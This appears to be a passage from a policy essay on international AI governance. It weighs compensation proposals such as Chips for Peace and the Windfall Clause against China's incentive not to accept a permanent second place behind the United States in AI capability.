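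Limits on AI could lock in a lead, depending on their form. Suppose the best American models score 100 on some measure of capability and the best Chinese ones 80. A freeze would keep them at 100 and 80. A ceiling of 100 for both would let China close the gap, and that might be worth more to China than any payment. But the United States would lose its lead, which Trump has said he intends to keep.

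| Objection | *Chips for Peace* | Dennis and colleagues' options | Windfall Clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain benefits | Recipients help set the terms, but no sum | Start with cheap, low-risk help | Binding promise, but only on huge profits |
| Loss of access | Procedures to check powerful members | Ways to hold givers to their promises | Cash, which recipients keep |
| Locked-in lead | Membership open to most countries, but the leaders keep control of chips | Shared resources and a say in the rules | Shares profits but not control |

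None of the three proposals would give China a reason to accept permanent second place in AI. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and his plan relies on excluding non-members from the chip supply, which gives China more reason to make its own chips. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If they are right, compensation could bring smaller countries into an agreement between the United States and China but could not replace that agreement.
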